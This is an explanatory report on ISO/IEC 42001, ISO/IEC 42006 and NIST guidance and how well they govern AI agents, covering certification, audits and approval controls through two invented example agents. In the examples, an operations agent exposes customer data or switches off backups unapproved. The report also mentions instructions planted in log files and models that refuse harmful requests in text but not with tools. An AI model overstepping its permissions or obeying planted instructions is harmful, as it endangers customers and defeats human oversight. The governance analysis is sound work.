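# ISO and NIST Standards for AI Risk Management and the Governance of AI Agents

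## What AI standards are and why agents are hard to fit into them

AI standards set out how organisations should build, test, use and oversee artificial intelligence. The two best known both date from 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST. Companies use them to organise their work on AI risk and to show customers and regulators that they have done it. Both appeared before the wide use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks themselves through email, code and other software. Much of the current argument about AI standards is about how well these earlier documents fit agents, and whether a company that follows them in one country can reuse the work in another.

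### Who writes the standards

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a non-governmental body with its secretariat in Geneva. The World Economic Forum's *International Organization for Standardization (ISO)* puts its membership at 173 national standards bodies, one per country. According to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*, some members are part of their country's government and others grew out of industry associations. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets standards for electrical technology. The two organisations run a joint committee for information technology, which is why AI standards carry the name ISO/IEC. ISO gets most of its money from selling its documents, so anyone who wants the exact wording of a standard normally has to buy it.

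An ISO standard starts as a proposal, which the members of the relevant committee have three months to vote on. A simple majority must approve it, and at least five members must actively support the project and nominate experts. A working group then writes drafts, and the committee comments and votes on them. Next, all ISO members vote on the text, which passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A final two-month vote follows under the same rule. The aim throughout is consensus, which for ISO does not require unanimity, only that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point.

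This process takes about three years on average, and ISO members review each standard at least once every five years. That is probably fast enough for most industries, but it is awkward for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, came out in December 2023. If it followed the average timetable, work on it began around the end of 2020, well before ChatGPT. Its first compulsory review need not happen until the end of 2028.

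The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a presidential order of September 2026 directs US executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" but leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

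NIST publishes early versions of its documents, asks the public for comments and revises them, without a vote by countries. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which adapts the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI, is typical. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of one part in January 2026, then took comments on the outline until mid-February before work on a first full draft. A separate draft from CAISSI, on how to evaluate the extra ability that people gain from AI, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Outsiders get several chances to object, but NIST decides what goes into the final text.

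### How voluntary documents acquire force

Neither ISO nor NIST can make a company follow what it publishes. ISO (2019) reminded its drafting committees that ISO standards are voluntary and that national law takes precedence over them. It also forbids drafters to write that users must or should comply with the law. ISO reasons that compliance is always mandatory, so a standard that only recommended it would mislead people.

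A standard usually becomes binding when a legislature or agency incorporates it into a law or rule, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Program on Regulation (2022). A regulator can cite a dated edition, so that the duty stays the same even after ISO revises the standard, or the latest edition, so that the duty changes with each revision. It can also keep an official list of standards and presume that a product that meets a listed standard also meets the law, as the European Union does with its harmonised standards.

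Contracts can have a similar effect, since a large customer may refuse to buy from a supplier without a certificate. A law can also reward compliance without requiring it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) notes that Colorado's first AI act treated the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. The state repealed and replaced that act in 2026.

Dhiman mainly objects to the many tables that match these documents to each other clause by clause. The tables tend to imply that a company that has satisfied one document has more or less satisfied the rest, even though the documents differ in legal status. The EU AI Act is a law that binds every company within its scope. The AI RMF is voluntary guidance, and no one can be certified for following it. ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, but companies can be certified against it because it contains requirements that an outside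 auditor can check.

ISO also publishes technical specifications, which sound stricter than standards but are more provisional. ISO uses them when a subject is still developing or when members cannot yet agree on a full International Standard. People can use a technical specification immediately and report their experience, and ISO may later turn it into a standard. ISO/IEC 22443, a technical specification still in draft, offers guidance on societal and ethical concerns about AI. This format may be more realistic for agents because they change so quickly, though it has weaker agreement behind it than a full standard.

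### Management systems, certificates and accreditation

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation runs some part of its work; *Management system*, from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces the formal ISO definition. A standard of this type sets requirements for those arrangements but largely leaves the organisation to choose its own aims. BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, likewise tells its customers that the standards do not set their goals. A cautious bank and an adventurous start-up could in principle both conform while accepting very different risks.

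Only some documents in the family can lead to a certificate. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* separates standards that contain requirements (Type A) from those that contain only guidance (Type B), and an organisation can claim conformance only with a Type A standard. The AI management system standard is Type A. It also shares its structure with the standards for quality and information security management systems, so a company that already runs one of those systems can extend it to AI.

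Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO includes laboratory testing, inspection and certification in the term. The usual procedure for management systems is an audit. A company may audit itself or its suppliers, but only an audit by an independent third party can lead to a certificate.

Certification is written assurance from a private certification body. ISO issues no certificates, so no company is "certified by ISO", although many advertisements come close to claiming it. Customers rely on the certification body's word, so they may reasonably want to know who checks that body.

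Accreditation is a check by a national accreditation body that a certification body is competent and works to international standards, chiefly ISO/IEC 17021-1 for those that audit management systems. ISO recommends that certification bodies follow that standard but doesn't require them to seek accreditation, so some certificates come from unaccredited bodies, some of which may be good. The accreditation bodies cooperate through Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which has taken over from the International Accreditation Forum, a name that still appears in older material.

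An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore a certification body's statement about how a company runs its AI work. It is not a test result for the AI product the company sells, though it is easy to mistake for one.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools such as email, code or payments. A chatbot asked to arrange a meeting suggests a time, while an agent reads the calendars, picks a slot, sends the invitations and tries another slot when someone declines. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes the difference in terms of duration: agents plan, call tools, keep track of their progress and act over many steps, so their effects build up.

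This report uses two invented agents to make the standards easier to compare. The recruitment agent ranks job applicants for an employer, writes to them and books interviews. The operations agent works for a company with an online service. It holds credentials for the company's live servers and changes settings overnight without approval.

The two agents are dangerous in different ways. Nearly everything the recruitment agent does is technically trivial, such as sending emails and adding calendar entries, but it can cause harm through its choice of who gets an email. If it ranks older applicants lower, nobody may notice until several hundred people have applied. The operations agent doesn't judge people, but one bad setting made overnight can take the service down or expose customer data to the internet before an engineer wakes up.

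### Where agents strain the standards

The most obvious difficulty is that an agent takes actions as well as producing text. When a system only produces text, a person can usually discard a bad answer before it has consequences. When the operations agent changes a setting, nobody checks the change before it takes effect. Tests of what a model writes are also limited evidence of what it will do. Koch and Wellbrock cite research in which a model that refused a harmful request in text did not reliably refuse it when using tools.

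An agent also picks its tools while it is running. The designer of the operations agent can list every tool it has but not the sequences in which it will use them, and the sequence is often what matters. Restarting a database is routine, for example, but doing so just after switching off the backups is reckless, even if the agent has permission for each step. Some of the research reviewed by Koch and Wellbrock therefore proposes rules based on the agent's identity, the steps so far, the next step it proposes and the state of the organisation. A fixed list of permissions cannot express such a rule, and an instruction in the prompt cannot guarantee that the agent will follow it.

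It is also hard to establish exactly what an auditor has examined, because an agent's behaviour can change when its supplier updates the model, when a manager rewrites the prompt (the standing instructions that the agent works from) or when an administrator widens its permissions. Any of these changes can be made in an afternoon, without a change to the product's name. Suppose the recruitment agent at first only ranks applicants, and a person sends the letters. Once somebody connects it to the mail system, it can reject applicants by itself. Dhiman notes that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically runs for three years, with yearly audits in between. An agent may go through dozens of such changes in that time. This is also the best argument for a management system standard, because the company's procedure for approving changes may stay the same for three years even though the agent will not,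 and an auditor can check whether people follow that procedure.

Finally, an agent may pass work to other agents. The recruitment agent could leave scheduling to a calendar agent from a different supplier, which might call on yet another agent. If an applicant receives a message that reveals something confidential, the employer has to work out which agent sent it and on whose authority. It may also find that its own controls stopped applying after the first handover. A certificate for the employer's management system would not cover how the calendar agent's supplier runs its business. NIST plans separate sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, which suggests that it does not regard a group as simply several single agents.

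### From a written duty to a blocked action

These difficulties share what Koch and Wellbrock call the "governance-to-action closure gap". The ISO and NIST documents set out what an organisation should govern and monitor, but not where in a running system a check should sit, how it should block an unsafe action, or which records would let somebody reconstruct a disputed action. For example, a company's written policy may require a human to approve risky changes to live servers. The company still needs a system that can recognise a particular command as risky, hold it, find a human to review it and log the answer while the agent is working.

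Dhiman finds a similar gap by comparing what each document governs. The EU AI Act governs AI systems, classed by their intended purpose, and the companies that supply or use them. The AI RMF governs the management of risk over a system's life, and ISO/IEC 42001 governs the organisation. None of them is built around individual actions, which are how an agent causes harm.

The generality of these documents is defensible. NIST framed the AI RMF around outcomes so that it would remain usable as the technology changed, and a document that prescribed controls for the agents of 2023 would be outdated by now. Koch and Wellbrock themselves regard the documents as a foundation that engineers have to translate into technical controls. They synthesised 24 sources and ran no experiments, so they can show that the documents leave a gap but not how often companies fail to fill it.

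They propose filling it with a test of four questions about any requirement. Can the system observe the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough for a machine to apply? Is there time to step in without defeating the task? If enforcement fails, can somebody reconstruct what happened from the records? If the answer to the first three is yes, the requirement is a candidate for an automatic check at the moment of action. If the answer to any of those three is no but the records are good, an audit afterwards is the better tool. Rules that depend on contested values need human judgement, and some requirements can only be met in the design of the system.

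The operations agent does fairly well on this test. Software can enforce "No change to the payment servers without approval" because the rule is clear, compliance is observable, and a ten-minute pause will rarely ruin the job. The recruitment agent's rule, "Rank applicants fairly", is harder to enforce because people disagree about what fairness requires, and unfairness may not be visible in any single ranking. The employer can keep good records, look for patterns across many applicants and have a person review doubtful cases, but it cannot buy a filter that blocks each unfair ranking as it occurs.

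## ISO/IEC 42001: requirements for how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation, whatever its size or sector, that provides or uses products or services that include AI. The standard, whose formal title begins *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), is a little over fifty pages long. European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in March 2026, and the Bureau of Indian Standards has an identical national edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

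Clauses 1 to 3 cover preliminaries such as definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements that an auditor checks, which use the word "shall". Annex A lists controls, and Annex B explains how an organisation might apply them. Two further annexes suggest objectives, sources of risk and ways to combine the standard with others. An organisation can address the clauses in any order, but they are easiest to understand in sequence.

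### Clauses 4 to 10

Clause 4 requires an organisation to identify the laws, contracts and other circumstances that affect its use of AI, the people with a stake in that use, and its own role towards each AI system, such as provider, producer or customer. The organisation uses this information to set a written scope for its AI management, which may cover only part of the organisation. A certificate may therefore not cover all of a company's AI systems, since the company could include its recruitment software in the scope and leave out its operations agent.

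Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose, gives a framework for setting objectives, and includes commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving. Top management must also assign responsibility for keeping the management system in line with the standard and for reporting on its performance. The same person can do both, and no clause requires an AI committee or a chief AI officer.

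Clause 6 requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and then to establish a process for assessing risks. The standard defines risk broadly as the "effect of uncertainty", so a risk can be good or bad. For each risk, the organisation considers the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, estimates the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its criteria. The process must give consistent and comparable results when repeated.

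The organisation then decides what to do about each risk, a step called risk treatment. It chooses its controls, compares them with Annex A in case it has missed something, and records its choices in a statement of applicability. It also writes a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains, so that someone is responsible for it.

The clause also requires an impact assessment of how an AI system's intended use or foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. This overlaps with the risk assessment, but the risk assessment starts from the organisation's objectives, while the impact assessment starts from the people the system affects. The organisation must consider the results of the impact assessment when it assesses risk. Dhiman describes impact assessments as necessary where a system has high potential impact. The clause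 sets no such threshold, although Annex B lets an organisation define when an assessment is needed.

Clause 7 covers support: money and equipment, competent staff, internal awareness, communication and control of documents. An organisation must keep evidence that the people who affect its AI performance are competent through education, training or experience.

Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans. The organisation must run its controls, monitor whether they work, manage planned changes and review the consequences of unplanned ones. It must also control the relevant products and services that it buys from others. It must repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and around significant changes. A new risk assessment is due when significant changes "are proposed or occur", and a new impact assessment when they "are proposed to occur". If a supplier alters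 its model without notice, the organisation plainly has to repeat the risk assessment but arguably not the impact assessment. This difference may just be loose drafting, and a sensible company would repeat both.

Clause 9 requires the organisation to decide what to measure, how and when. It also requires internal audits to check whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own rules, and whether people follow it. Employees can do these audits if they are objective and impartial. Top management then reviews the whole system at planned intervals and decides what to change.

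Clause 10 applies when something has gone wrong. The organisation must correct the problem, deal with its consequences, look for the cause, check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, and later review whether the correction worked.

Meeting these requirements produces a lot of documentation. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025) lists what an organisation would typically keep: the policy and scope, the risk assessment and treatment plan, the statement of applicability, impact assessments, competence records, monitoring results and event logs, internal audit reports, and management review results.

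### Annex A and the statement of applicability

The table in Annex A lists 38 controls in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, though some summaries of the standard give the total as 39. The controls are grouped under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and relationships with suppliers and customers. Ten control objectives state what the controls are for. Each heading has one objective, except the life cycle heading, which has two.

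The objective for data, for instance, is that the organisation understands the role and effects of data in its AI systems. Its five controls cover managing data, acquiring it, checking its quality, recording where it came from and preparing it for use. Most of the 38 controls in the annex are similarly administrative, and 25 of them require the organisation to document something.

Annex A is formally part of the requirements, but an organisation doesn't have to use every control in it. It must consider the list and explain its choices in a statement of applicability, which sets out all the controls it considers necessary and the reasons for including or excluding each one. It could justify excluding a control if its risk assessment found no need for it and no law or contract requires it. The organisation can also add its own controls, and must do so if Annex A isn't enough to treat the risks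 it has found. It doesn't have to justify departures from the guidance in Annex B.

For a customer, the statement of applicability is probably the most informative document in the system, because it shows what the company decided, whereas a certificate shows only that the company made its decisions in an orderly way. But the standard requires a company to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a customer may have to ask for them and may not get them.

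### Three companion standards

ISO/IEC 22989 supplies the vocabulary for ISO/IEC 42001. It is the only document that ISO/IEC 42001 names as a normative reference, which makes its definitions part of the requirements. The reference is to the 2022 edition, so a newer edition would not by itself change what ISO/IEC 42001 means. ISO/IEC 22989 also gives a general model of an AI system's life cycle and describes the roles that an organisation can have towards a system. These roles help determine which requirements and controls apply, and to what extent.

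ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk management and, according to Dhiman, adapts ISO's general guidance, ISO 31000, to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have risk criteria and a repeatable process, and refers to ISO/IEC 23894 for help with deciding how much risk to accept and how to run the process. ISO/IEC 23894 also gives more detail on the sources of risk outlined in Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001. Several of these are relevant to agents, such as a high level of automation, a complicated environment and complacency about technology that has worked so far.

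The newest of the three, ISO/IEC 42005, covers impact assessment. It guides an organisation through identifying, evaluating and documenting the effects of an AI system and its foreseeable applications over the system's life. ISO/IEC JTC 1's plan for its AI subcommittee, *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), dates the standard's publication to May 2025. By then, ISO/IEC 42001 had required impact assessments for 17 months, with only a few pages in Annex B on how to do them.

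An organisation can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following ISO/IEC 23894 or ISO/IEC 42005, because ISO/IEC 42001 mentions ISO/IEC 23894 only in notes and guidance and was published before ISO/IEC 42005. A company that already has a good method for assessing risk can keep it.

### The operations agent: one full pass

Suppose the company with the operations agent wants to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 and includes the agent in the scope of its AI management system. It built the agent around a model rented from an AI supplier, so it is both the supplier's customer and the agent's producer. The details that follow are invented, but they are the kind the clauses call for.

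In the first entry in the company's risk register, the agent tries to clear a storage warning at three in the morning and makes a private store of customer records public. Nobody notices until the engineers arrive at eight. The company rates the likelihood as low because the agent made this kind of mistake only twice in several hundred trial runs. It still rates the risk as unacceptable because its criteria rule out any exposure of personal data that could last for hours without a human knowing.

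In the impact assessment, the company considers the same event from the customers' side. A leaked address is a nuisance for most customers, but it could be dangerous for one who is hiding from a violent former partner. A risk register that counted only fines and lost business would leave out this danger. The company also considers misuse. An attacker might plant an instruction in a log file that the agent reads, or a hurried engineer might tell the agent to ignore a pre-holiday ban on changes. The company then adds these findings to the risk assessment and raises the rating for consequences.

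The company then chooses its controls. Part of its statement of applicability might look like this:

| Control | Decision | What the company does, or why it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A.4.2 Resource documentation | Include | Lists the model, the prompt, and every tool and credential that the agent has |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Include | Tries each new version on a copy of the live system, with a pass mark that the company sets |
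| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Include | Records each command, the setting before and after it, and the name of any approver |
| A.7.2 Data for development | Exclude | The company does not train the model |
| A.9.3 Objectives for responsible use | Include | Requires an engineer's approval before the agent changes who can read customer data |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Include | Obliges the supplier by contract to give notice of changes to the model |
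| The company's own control | Add | Makes the agent's credentials expire every morning |

The agent could still take the service down with a change that doesn't need approval because it doesn't affect access to data. The head of infrastructure accepts this remaining risk in writing as part of approving the treatment plan, and the agent goes live.

Three months later, an internal auditor reads the logs and notices that the engineer on call approves most requests within four seconds. The company's procedure requires the engineer to read the proposed change first, so this is a nonconformity. The company finds that the engineer rushes because the agent requests approval forty times a night, mostly for trivial changes to test files. It shortens the list of changes that need approval, looks for the same problem in its other approval queues, and checks the response times again a month later. It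 records the problem, its response and whether the response worked.

The standard works fairly well here because its cycle of logging, auditing and correction at least gives someone a reason to look for problems that develop after launch. A one-off test before launch would not have revealed that the human check had become a formality.

### Where the text gives no answer

In this example, however, the company chose almost all the details of its safeguards itself. ISO/IEC 42001 required it to identify what could go wrong and document what it would do, but gave no guidance on which changes need an engineer's approval or how long a credential should last.

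The approvals in Annex B concern decisions about the system as a whole, such as whether to start using it or whether a new version is ready to go live. The guidance on human oversight comes closer to covering individual actions, as it suggests human reviewers who check a system's outputs and have authority to override its decisions. However, it offers no way to decide which outputs need a reviewer or whether the review has to come before the action. The timing of the review may be all that matters when an agent sends a payment or deletes a file.

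ISO/IEC 42001 does not address an agent's own permissions. In the requirements and guidance of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the word "permission" occurs only in a note about who may view or change documents. A company could give its agent a permanent administrator's password and still conform, if its risk assessment supported that choice and the right manager accepted the remaining risk. Annex D recommends combining the standard with ISO/IEC 27001, the information security management standard, and a company that uses both would probably deal with passwords and access there. Someone would still have to decide how the rules for staff accounts apply to an agent, since unlike staff it can run all night and never leaves the company.

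Annex A has a control for "tooling resources". Annex B's examples of these are mostly things that engineers use to build AI, such as algorithms, evaluation methods and software for preparing data, though the term could be misread as meaning the tools that an agent can use. A company can list its agent's email account and payment access as components of the system, as the one in the example did, but no control prompts it to.

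Under Annex A, an organisation should keep logs at least while an AI system is in use. Annex B suggests recording when people use the system, the data it works on and any outputs outside its intended range. The list doesn't include each command and approval, but it is open-ended, so a company can add them. An investigator would need those records to find out why the operations agent switched off the backups. Annex B also suggests a plan for returning an AI system to an earlier version after a failure, but doing so wouldn't restore a database that the agent had deleted.

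The standard also leaves unclear when a change is significant enough to require a new assessment. Annex B helps somewhat by mentioning significant changes in a system's purpose, level of automation or the sensitivity of its data. Connecting the recruitment agent to the mail system so it can reject applicants by itself would surely count. Rewording its prompt may or may not count, and companies will judge this differently.

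ISO/IEC 42001 was evidently written with a different kind of AI in mind than agents. Annex B's discussion of measuring performance gives classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction as examples of tasks, and the F1 score as its example of a metric. The F1 score combines two types of error, false alarms and missed cases, into a single number. Such a measure works well for a spam filter and tolerably for the part of the recruitment agent that sorts applicants, but it is little use for judging whether the operations agent should have restarted a database.

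### Process without a performance threshold

A critic could object that even if ISO filled these gaps, the standard would guarantee very little, because it contains no maximum error rate and no test that an AI system has to pass. Annex B suggests that an organisation choose a metric and then the value it expects the system to reach. As Dhiman points out, the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

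As with the AI RMF, the reply is that a standard without fixed thresholds can cover technology that its drafters did not foresee. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, gives 18 to 36 months as the usual time from proposal to publication of a standard and describes this as too slow for agentic AI. A committee trying to keep a list of pass marks up to date would always be working on the previous generation of technology. The report adds that standards bodies struggle to write rules about contested values such as fairness for countries with different legal systems. Dozens of national members would be unlikely to agree on how far the recruitment agent's rankings may differ between older and younger applicants.

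The standard's text partly supports this reply. Clause 6 requires an organisation to identify controls beyond Annex A wherever its risk treatment needs them. A company that judges unattended changes to live servers an unacceptable risk cannot leave them uncontrolled just because Annex A doesn't mention them. In this sense the standard already applies to agents and will apply to the systems that follow them.

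The reply is weaker as a defence of what a customer can learn from a certificate, because the standard relies on the organisation's own view of its risks. If the organisation fails to notice a danger, or sets its criteria so that a night-long outage counts as acceptable, it can follow the later clauses properly and still manage the wrong risks. The requirement for consistent results limits this a little, because a company can't easily rate the same risk as high in March and low in April to meet a launch date. But the requirement only compares the company's assessments with each other, not with those of other companies. Someone choosing between two suppliers of agents would learn more from their statements of applicability and test results than from the fact that both are certified.

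### Work on agents in SC 42

Guidance written for agents could fill some of the gaps without setting any pass marks. SC 42, which prepared ISO/IEC 42001, is the obvious body to write it. In September 2025 it had 40 published documents and 61 active projects. Agents appear in the roadmaps of two of SC 42's working groups in the plan that ISO/IEC JTC 1 circulated that month.

The group on data listed "Data management for Agentic AI Context management" for the following 12 months. An agent's context is the information available to it when it decides what to do, so this work could help with problems such as an attacker hiding an instruction in a log file. The group on use cases planned to identify, within 36 months, possible projects on AI agents and on teams of people and machines. Both entries are roadmap ideas that have not yet become formal proposals.

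The working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 intended to consider within 36 months whether its existing standards need revision, which would be around the time of the compulsory review in 2028. Meanwhile, SC 42 has started a project on guidance for implementing ISO/IEC 42001, which may be the quickest place to add advice on approvals and permissions, if the members want to.

The planned ISO/IEC 24970 could also help with records. According to a resolution by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), it will cover requirements and guidance for logging events in AI systems. Its value for agents will depend on whether those events include individual actions and their approvals.

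SC 42 has also begun to look at assessing AI systems themselves, rather than the organisations that run them. ISO (2026) listed two proposals in April. Proposal 26741 is for a framework for describing AI systems for conformity assessment, and members began voting on it on 22 April 2026 (stage 10.20 in ISO's numbering). Proposal 26582 concerns how to assess whether an AI system functions correctly, and voting closed on 30 April (stage 10.60). Neither title mentions agents. Both are on ISO's 36-month track, so neither standard is likely to appear before 2029.

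ISO (2026) listed a proposal from its blockchain committee called "Agent Trustworthiness", on which voting began on 7 August. The title doesn't make clear whether it means AI agents. ITU's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026) is a formal message that ITU's security study group approved on 30 July. It describes the group's programme on AI agents to SC 42 and the joint committee's security subcommittee, and invites them to join a new group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents.

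## ISO/IEC 42006: how a certification audit works and what it can show about agents

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must convince outside auditors that it meets the standard. The certificate's value depends on who the auditors are, how much time they have and which records they read. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, adds rules for auditing AI management systems to the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1.

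### The chain of trust

An accreditation body checks the certification body, which audits the company. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025. It named Schellman as the certification body and the ANSI National Accreditation Board as the organisation that had accredited Schellman (Anthropic, 2025).

India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) publishes the form it uses for part of this check, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The form lists the clauses of both standards. Beside each clause, the certification body writes which of its procedures meets the requirement, and NABCB's assessors enter yes or no and add comments. Staff from an accreditation body can also observe an audit to see whether the auditors work as their documents describe.

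The accreditation body and the auditors both mostly examine documents and a sample of the work. The accreditation body does not repeat the audits, and the auditors do not have to test the company's AI, so a customer who relies on the certificate may be relying on people who have never seen the product run.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds to the general rules

The company pays the certification body that audits it, so one that fails too many clients may lose business. ISO/IEC 17021-1 deals with this mainly by separating auditing from advice. A certification body may not sell management system consultancy, and it may not carry out internal audits for clients it certifies. If it has done a company's internal audits, the recognised remedy is to wait two years before certifying that company.

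ISO/IEC 42006 adds subjects on which certification bodies may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients, including information security, data protection and risk management. It also bars them from carrying out an internal audit and calling it an inspection. Auditors may teach public courses if the content is generic, but they may not recommend specific solutions to a client. An auditor who thinks the operations agent has too much access can record a problem but cannot tell the company which permissions to remove.

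Under these rules, the company being audited still chooses and pays the certification body. The certification body must be able to show that commercial pressure does not affect its decisions, but this is a weaker safeguard than having someone other than the company choose it.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets more specific competence requirements than the general rules. Each auditor needs university-level education or equivalent training, 24 hours of relevant training, and recent auditing experience. They must also have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection and at least a year of work involving AI. The team must know all the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 and the laws that apply to AI. It must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system, which is probably the most useful skill for auditing agents.

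One year of experience with AI is not much, and an auditor could have spent it on image recognition rather than agents. The certification body has to define the technical areas its teams understand, but the examples in ISO/IEC 42006 are fields such as computer vision and data mining and uses such as fraud detection. A careful certification body could treat agents as a separate area, but nothing requires it to. Experience with AI audits is also scarce. A team leader normally needs to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three information security audits can count instead.

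The third addition is a method for calculating audit time. In the final draft of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2025), the calculation starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and then allows adjustments. Sensiba, an audit firm, has published a table of starting figures that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. In that table, an AI producer with up to ten people in AI work starts at five auditor days, and one with 126 to 175 people starts at 13. A company with several roles starts at 6.5 and 17.5 days for the same sizes.

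If 12 people work on AI at the company with the operations agent, Sensiba's table gives eight auditor days, because the company is both a producer and a customer. If the same 12 people later run fifty agents, the starting figure is still eight. The certification body can add days, since ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it to consider complexity and risk. But headcount is an awkward starting point for agents, because a company that hands more of its AI work to agents may end up with fewer people and a shorter audit.

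### From application to certificate

The company first proposes a scope. It has some freedom in choosing one, but the certification body must make sure the scope includes all the significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The risk assessment must also cover connections to services outside the scope. For example, if the recruitment agent leaves scheduling to another supplier's calendar agent, the employer has to consider what could go wrong in the handover.

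The certification body then asks whether the company needs to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need this material, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access. This could easily happen with agents, because their logs may contain customers' data and their prompts may be trade secrets.

Stage 1 of the audit is largely a document review. The auditors read the policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and other documents to learn how the management system is supposed to work and whether the company is ready. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, written by a certification body for its customers, describes a visit that usually lasts two days and includes a review with top management. The auditors then report any concerns that could become formal failures later, so the company can fix them.

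In stage 2 the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch people work and read records. For the operations agent, the company committed in its statement of applicability to have an engineer approve any change to who can read customer data. An auditor might pick thirty such changes from the log and ask for the approval record of each. If two records are missing, the company has failed to follow its own procedure, even if both changes were harmless.

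Besides checking the company against its own promises, the auditors must confirm that it has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for. They can therefore challenge a company that gave its agent an administrator's password and barely considered the consequences. How far they pursue this is up to their judgement, and a company with a plausible written argument will probably satisfy them.

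Stage 2 may also come too early to reveal much. SureCloud, a compliance software vendor, says a company that already has good information security governance can realistically prepare for certification in 90 days. A company that moves this fast may have only a few weeks of records for auditors to read.

#### Sampling

ISO/IEC 17021-1 asks for "appropriate sampling" and requires the auditors to tell the company, in the closing meeting and in their report, that they looked only at a sample. The rarer a fault is, the more likely a sample is to miss it. If 1% of the operations agent's approvals lack a proper record, a random sample of 300 approvals has about a 95% chance of including at least one without a proper record. If one run in 100,000 goes badly wrong, a random sample of 300 runs has about a 0.3% chance of including such a run.

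Audits therefore detect repeated failures well but often miss rare ones. This is acceptable for many management systems, because a single badly filed form does little damage, but an agent can do most of its damage in one run.

#### Grading of failures

Auditors grade each nonconformity as major or minor. Roughly, a failure is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results. If the company changed the operations agent's model once without a new risk assessment, an auditor would probably call that minor. If the company had no way of noticing that its supplier had changed the model, the failure would look major.

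The auditors must tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement and to evidence, and they may not suggest its cause or how to fix it. For a major nonconformity, the certification body must verify the correction before it grants a certificate. If it cannot do this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, it only needs to accept the company's plan to correct it, so a newly certified company may still have known minor nonconformities.

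The people who decide on certification must be different from those who carried out the audit. The certificate gives the scope, the dates and the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. It must also state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services as certified. However, ISO/IEC (2025) allows a separate product certification scheme to use the certificate as evidence, which avoids duplicate testing.

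A certificate's scope can show whether agents are covered. ServiceNow, a business software company, publishes the scope of its certificate, which covers the management system supporting its AI, "including the agents, tools, and utilities" that use its own or other companies' models. The scope also gives the company's roles as producer and provider and refers to a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025, so a customer knows which document to ask for. If a company doesn't publish its scope, anyone can normally ask the certification body for it and for the certificate's current status.

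### Surveillance and renewal

A certificate lasts three years. The certification body makes a surveillance visit in each of the first two years and carries out a renewal audit in the third. The first surveillance visit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, and at least one must take place in each calendar year before the renewal year. As worded, these rules allow the gap between visits to be much longer than a year. If a certificate is granted in January, visits in February of that year and December of the next would be enough, though they would be 22 months apart.

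Surveillance visits take place on site but need not cover the whole management system. The auditors look at internal audits, management reviews, complaints, earlier nonconformities and any changes. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to adapt these visits to the risks of the client's AI systems and to justify how it did so. The auditors could spend most of a visit on a newly installed agent. The renewal audit covers the whole management system, and the certification body must finish it before the certificate expires.

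Between visits, the company must promptly report anything that may affect its ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new key staff and major changes to processes, but not a new AI model. The list is open-ended, but if a supplier updates its model, the company could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report because its own procedures haven't changed.

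The certification body can also audit at short notice, for example after a complaint, and it must suspend a certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements. Both measures depend on somebody noticing a problem and telling the certification body.

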